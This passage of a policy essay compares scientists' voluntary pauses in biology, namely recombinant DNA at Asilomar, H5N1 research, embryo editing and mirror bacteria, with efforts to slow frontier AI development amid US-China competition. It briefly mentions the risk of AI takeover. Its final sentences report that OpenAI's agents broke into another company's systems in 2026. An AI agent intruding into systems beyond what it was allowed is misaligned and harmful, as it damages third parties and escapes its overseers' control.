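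If American companies slowed down, their lead over Chinese developers might also shrink by less than the length of the delay. Askell and colleagues note that companies in second place can often benefit from the leader's research without paying for it. If Chinese developers learn a lot from American models, they would have less to learn from during a slowdown. This is less reassuring if they can keep advancing without that help. Axios reports that American companies and policymakers fear losing the lead to China, whose open-weight models are closing the gap.

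American researchers might find better methods during a slowdown and hold them in reserve, which could help the United States catch up if China pulled ahead. But Larsen and colleagues point out that these methods could leak or be stolen, and the pause would then have given Chinese developers both the time and the means to overtake American ones.

Larsen and Dean think the year they hope to gain would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, so they think governments should use it to set up a more lasting regime. Amodei thinks the lead is usually no more than a year, so Larsen and Dean's plan could use up all of it.

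An agreement with China would need a different kind of penalty, because no court could fine both sides. Each government could threaten to let its own companies resume if the other side cheated, but the threat would work only if it detected the cheating before the other side had gained much. Inspectors would therefore need regular access to data centres in both countries, which the two governments' hotline for AI incidents does not provide.

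## Which differences between biology and AI explain the weaker restraint?

Paul Berg, who led the call for the 1974 moratorium, thought it had worked partly because of who employed the scientists. In a 2008 essay for *Nature*, he recalled that scientists had raised concerns before politicians or journalists did. Quartz's *The Asilomar genetics conference offers hints for AI ethics* summarises his view that most of the scientists worked in public institutions, so they could meet and say what they thought. He warned that it would be too late for this once corporate scientists dominated a field.

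Berg's argument was about science in general. Quartz extended it to AI in 2023 because most AI scientists work for private companies. Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* repeats Quartz's argument in nearly the same words, so it adds no independent opinion. Berg himself commented on AI in 2009, after a small group of AI researchers met at Asilomar to discuss their field's future. He urged scientists to talk to the public before the two sides became as entrenched as they had over genetically modified food.

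Private ownership probably helps explain the weaker restraint in AI, but companies were involved in recombinant DNA too. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) traces disputes over commercialization back to the first plans for gene cloning in the 1970s. Eli Lilly, the main producer of insulin, sent someone to the 1975 meeting. Berg told Grace that companies followed the NIH guidelines more closely than almost any university did, even though the guidelines did not bind companies. Companies had plants in communities that might have picketed them, and they could afford better facilities.

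However, the guidelines let those companies keep developing products. Private owners may accept expensive precautions but still refuse to stop, much as AI companies have done with their written commitments. The rule also doesn't cover every company. Third World Network (2020), a campaign group, points out that American companies without federal research money still need a biosafety committee only if they handle certain dangerous pathogens.

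Ownership matters mainly because whoever pays for research can attach conditions. David Baltimore, who helped organise the 1975 meeting, told Grace that NIH then supplied more than 90% of research money, and that the American Cancer Society and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute followed its rules. The size of the field might also matter. The astronomer Martin Rees wrote in 2003 that a voluntary consensus would be far harder to reach than in 1975, because there were many more scientists and they competed harder. A request is also easier to follow if it specifies the dangerous step. Baltimore recalled that Berg's committee asked for less restraint on one group of experiments because colleagues would have been slower to accept the vaguer arguments against them.

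Four more conditions might explain the difference: whether experts agree on the danger, whether containment offers a safe way to resume, how much people earn by continuing, and whether a funder or a state backs the request. Berg thought the idea of weakened bacteria had changed many people's minds at Asilomar. Legal risk also influenced them. On the last evening, the law professor Roger Dworkin explained that scientists could be liable for any harm they caused, and Berg remembered that several of them "blanched".

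Biologists have tried to restrain themselves several times since, which helps to separate these conditions from anything peculiar to the field.

### Bird flu

H5N1 is a bird flu that rarely infects people but kills many of those it infects. In 2011 two laboratories altered it so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* recounts that Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin sent his results to *Nature*, and Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands sent his to *Science*. On 20 December the US government asked both journals to leave out the details, according to Nature's *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research* (2012).

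A month later, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced that they would stop such work for 60 days. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Flu researchers pause for thought* (2012), the pause covered research likely to produce H5N1 viruses that spread more easily among mammals, and any experiment with live viruses already known to spread among ferrets. Like the biologists of 1974, the signers were suspending their own experiments, and other specialists could easily recognise which experiments the pause covered.

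The pause lasted a year, six times as long as the signers had promised. Nobody had the formal power to enforce it, but the signers had good reason to expect that somebody might soon have that power. CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* reports that Fouchier acknowledged worrying about a government move to stop the research. "It's a pity that it has come to this," he said. The heads of NIH and of its infectious-disease institute, which had paid for both studies, praised the scientists for pausing.

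The signers never agreed that their work was too dangerous. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* notes that they defended its safety and importance even as they paused it. In October 2012, three leading signers argued in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka, 2012) that governments had had time to examine the risks. Those governments disagreed about containment. Dutch advisers thought an enhanced version of the second-highest level was enough, while Canada required the highest.

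The signers ended the pause in January 2013, but told colleagues in countries that had not yet settled their rules, including the United States, to keep waiting. Kawaoka argued that the altered virus needed only nine mutations and that two of them were already circulating in the wild, according to Scientific American's *Research into Contagious Bird Flu Starts After Moratorium*. Fouchier expected the findings to help people watch for dangerous strains.

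The government imposed the next pause. In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax, smallpox and H5N1 in federal laboratories, the Obama administration stopped funding some "gain-of-function" experiments, which give a virus new abilities. According to the white paper *Gain-of-Function Research*, the pause covered work on influenza, SARS and MERS that could reasonably be expected to make the virus more harmful or more contagious in mammals through the airways. NIH later exempted some projects. In December 2017, officials replaced the pause with a special review of risky proposals before funding. The pause had lasted three times as long as the voluntary one, but it did not bind laboratories that used other money.

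### Gene-edited babies

Editing the genes of an embryo changes nearly every cell of the resulting child, who can pass the change on. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington declared that it would be irresponsible to try this in a pregnancy until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed that it was appropriate. They allowed laboratory research to continue. The request was clear, scientists widely supported it, and almost everyone who could have tried the procedure refrained.

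In November 2018, He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. The second summit, then about to open in Hong Kong, condemned his work but rejected a blanket moratorium, according to KQED's *Science summit denounces gene edited babies claim but rejects moratorium*. Baltimore, who chaired the summit, said editing might one day let parents with a disease-causing mutation have healthy children of their own.

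Chinese guidelines had prohibited the procedure since 2003 but set no clear penalty. Provincial investigators found that He Jiankui had raised his own money and evaded supervision. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, and in 2021 China made implanting an edited embryo a crime in itself. In the United States, Congress has used the annual budget since December 2015 to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial of the procedure.

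The norm failed because one person with his own funding could break it. It may now be harder to uphold. NPR's *The tech behind genetically modified babies is getting a reboot* (2025) describes a revival of interest that alarms many bioethicists. One of them, Hank Greely of Stanford, compared it to Silicon Valley's habit of moving fast and breaking things, except that here "the things you are breaking are babies".

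### Mirror bacteria

Most of the molecules of life occur naturally in only one of two mirror-image forms. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of the opposite forms. Immune systems might fail to recognise it, and the viruses and microbes that limit ordinary bacteria might not be able to attack it. It could then spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

In December 2024, 38 scientists writing in *Science* asked colleagues not to create mirror organisms unless strong evidence emerged that they would be safe, and asked funders not to pay for the work. They did not object to making individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs. The signers included Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who had been working towards a mirror cell and stopped.

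Nobody is known to have defied the request, but complying has so far required little sacrifice. The 38 scientists who signed it thought that making a mirror bacterium was probably at least a decade away, so most researchers gave up only a distant possibility. The request had no legal force. It depended on the signers' reputation and on funders' willingness to refuse grants, neither of which would deter someone who wanted a weapon. Dwarkesh Podcast's *A billion years of evolution in a single afternoon*, an interview with the geneticist George Church, one of the signers, lists "weaponized mirror life" among the possible results of recent progress in biology.

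### The cases side by side

| Case | Who pays | Who can do it | Is the dangerous step clear? | Do experts agree on the danger? | Is there a safe way to resume? | Gain from continuing | Does a funder or state back it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | Mostly NIH | Dozens of laboratories | Yes | Divided | Yes | Mainly scientific credit | NIH, formally from 1976 | Pause held for seven months; binding rules followed |
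| H5N1 pause, 2012 | Mostly governments | A few laboratories | Yes | Divided | Yes | Mainly credit | Funder approved | Held for a year |
| US funding pause, 2014–17 | US government | A few laboratories | Yes | Divided | Yes, after review | Mainly credit | Yes | Held for three years, with exemptions |
| Edited embryos, from 2015 | Mixed | Many clinics and laboratories | Yes | Mostly | Not yet | Fame, perhaps profit | Weakly in China until 2019 | Broken in 2018 |
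| Mirror bacteria, from 2024 | Mostly public funders | Nobody yet | Yes | Mostly | No | Small so far | Scientists asked funders to | No known breach |
| Asilomar AI Principles, 2017 | Companies and universities | Many | No | Divided | Nobody stopped | Large | No | Little visible change |
| GPT-2 staged release, 2019 | OpenAI | A few groups, soon including students | Yes | Most doubted it | Yes, in steps | Small | No | Nine-month delay; copied after six |
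| AI publication norms, 2018–21 | Companies and universities | Thousands of authors | Rarely | Divided | Rarely | Mainly credit | One conference, in part | Not adopted |
| Six-month pause, 2023 | Companies | A handful of companies | Roughly | Divided | Not defined | Large | No | No announced pause |
| Company safety commitments, from 2023 | Companies | A handful of companies | Partly | Divided | Yes, with safeguards | Large | Disclosure laws, from 2026 | Easier promises kept; promises to stop weakened |
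| Pacing, 2026 | Companies | A handful of companies | Not agreed | Divided, but more leaders worried | Partly | Very large | For audits, not for slowing down | Short delays at single companies |

Two conditions fit the results best. Restraint was usually stronger where people had little to earn by continuing, and where a funder or a state backed the request or seemed likely to. OpenAI's delay with GPT-2, which it was not selling, fits this pattern, though its cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 fits less well.

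Asking researchers to hold off on a clearly defined step seems to help, but it isn't enough. All five requests in biology defined one, including the request that He Jiankui ignored. People also accept a pause more easily when there is a safe way to resume, and this is where AI companies are at the greatest disadvantage. The biologists could describe the air locks and weakened bacteria that would let them restart, but nobody can yet specify the safeguards that would make a much more capable AI model safe to train.

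The number of people who can do the work explains less than Rees supposed. Fewer companies could have trained a model beyond GPT-4 in 2023 than laboratories could join DNA in 1974, yet none of those companies announced a pause. A norm is still easier to break when more people can do the work, as the students who copied GPT-2 showed. Agreement among experts doesn't explain the difference any better. The flu researchers stopped even though they thought their work was safe, and He Jiankui went ahead despite a broad consensus against what he did.

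The table cannot show which of the best-fitting conditions mattered, because they tend to occur together. Biologists usually had public money, little to earn and a funder watching them, while AI companies had none of these. Two episodes outside the table help a little. Biotechnology companies in the late 1970s had private money and hopes of profit, but still followed NIH's precautions. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew a very valuable product within days because of a government order. Outside pressure can apparently overcome the profit motive, at least when it is strong enough or requires only precautions.

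Eleven cases cannot prove much more than that. Seven yes-or-no conditions can combine in 128 ways, and the cases cover only a few of them. The cases are also not independent, since Baltimore had a leading role in both 1975 and 2018 and the same few companies appear in most of the later AI rows. New cases are rare. When the flu researchers paused, *Scientists to Pause Research on Deadly Strain of Bird Flu* (Grady, 2012) named only one earlier suspension of biomedical research in the United States, which began in 1974. Scientists who quietly abandon a dangerous idea leave no record. A single case can refute the claim that some condition guarantees restraint, as He Jiankui's did for expert consensus, but showing what causes restraint would take many more.

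### Whether AI could still copy 1975

Two radio reports from October 2026, NPR's *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety* (Fountain, 2026) and Here & Now's *What the AI race can learn from a historic pause* (2026), treat the biologists as a possible model for AI. The NPR report asks whether AI leaders could follow their example, given that no one wants to slow down unless everyone does.

AI companies could copy part of the Asilomar process by naming particular kinds of training, stopping them for a fixed period and setting a date to agree on conditions for resuming. They would find it harder to replace NIH's role as funder, because no single body pays for their work. A government could attach conditions like NIH's to its contracts, to computing power or to permission to sell a model.

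For several years, though, American policy mostly pushed the other way. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes the widespread belief that countries must drop safety rules to win the AI race. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. That May, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but it did not become law. Abiri thinks the strategy is self-defeating because leads are too short to be worth the lost safety. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems had shrunk from 9% to 2% in 13 months. In 1976, biologists had to satisfy a government agency that wanted more caution, but in 2025 the government was warning AI companies that caution might lose the race.

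Other writers doubt that the 1975 Asilomar meeting should be a model. *Taking responsibility* (Hurlbut, 2025) calls its reputation "near-mythic" and argues that self-governance gave scientists autonomy for a while but led to public distrust. An article on GMWatch, a site critical of genetic engineering, quotes Baltimore telling an audience in 1974 that the coming meeting was a way of "avoiding governmental responses". Cohen and Boyer, who invented the recombinant DNA method, later said that the atmosphere at Asilomar had made people afraid to vote as they wished. Berg also seems to have had doubts at one point. According to Distillations, when someone asked him in 1977 whether he regretted raising the alarm, he grinned and declined to answer. By 2008, however, he was calling the guidelines "remarkably effective".

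These criticisms weaken the case that the 1975 process was fair or public-spirited, but the experiments did stop. Recombinant DNA then turned out to be fairly safe, so the rules were never tested against the danger they were meant to prevent, which is a worse problem for anyone who wants to copy the process. Grace notes that the weakened bacteria were hardier than their designers believed. She also doubts that anyone can say whether the scientists would have stopped a large part of their field if the experiments had looked too dangerous to do at all. The long slowdown that some people want in AI is much closer to stopping a large part of a field than to a seven-month pause.

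The fiftieth-anniversary meeting, "The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology", gives little encouragement. It took place at the same site from 23 to 26 February 2025, and its agenda included pathogens and biological weapons, synthetic cells, and the combination of AI with biotechnology. In *The Asilomar 2025 conference, a pipe dream* (2025), Bossu complains that the participants failed to produce a joint statement. Bossu was writing for Inf'OGM, a French publication critical of genetically modified organisms, which also stresses how much the private sector's role had grown since 1975. The breadth of the agenda may explain the lack of a statement just as well, since the 1975 participants had to decide whether to lift one moratorium on a short list of experiments, while those in 2025 had no such decision to make.

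Some people would say that AI companies were right not to stop, because the hazards were too uncertain. James Watson came to think this about recombinant DNA, writing in 1979 that he "would not spend a penny" trying to find out whether the feared diseases existed. Since the diseases never appeared, the moratorium delayed useful research and prevented no known harm. Critics of the 2023 letter could reasonably fear the same result, with much greater losses.

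Uncertainty cannot explain why the biologists stopped and the companies did not, because the biologists were just as uncertain. It does affect whether stopping was worthwhile, which depends on both the likelihood of disaster and what is lost by stopping. Grace points out that someone can think a disaster unlikely and still sensibly prepare for it. Giving up two types of experiment for seven months was a minor sacrifice to reduce even a small chance of an epidemic. Companies would have lost more by going six months without larger models in 2023, when they had little evidence of serious danger.

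That argument had weakened by the autumn of 2026, because OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems. Berg and his colleagues could cite no comparable incident in 1974, when no recombinant organism was known to have harmed anyone.
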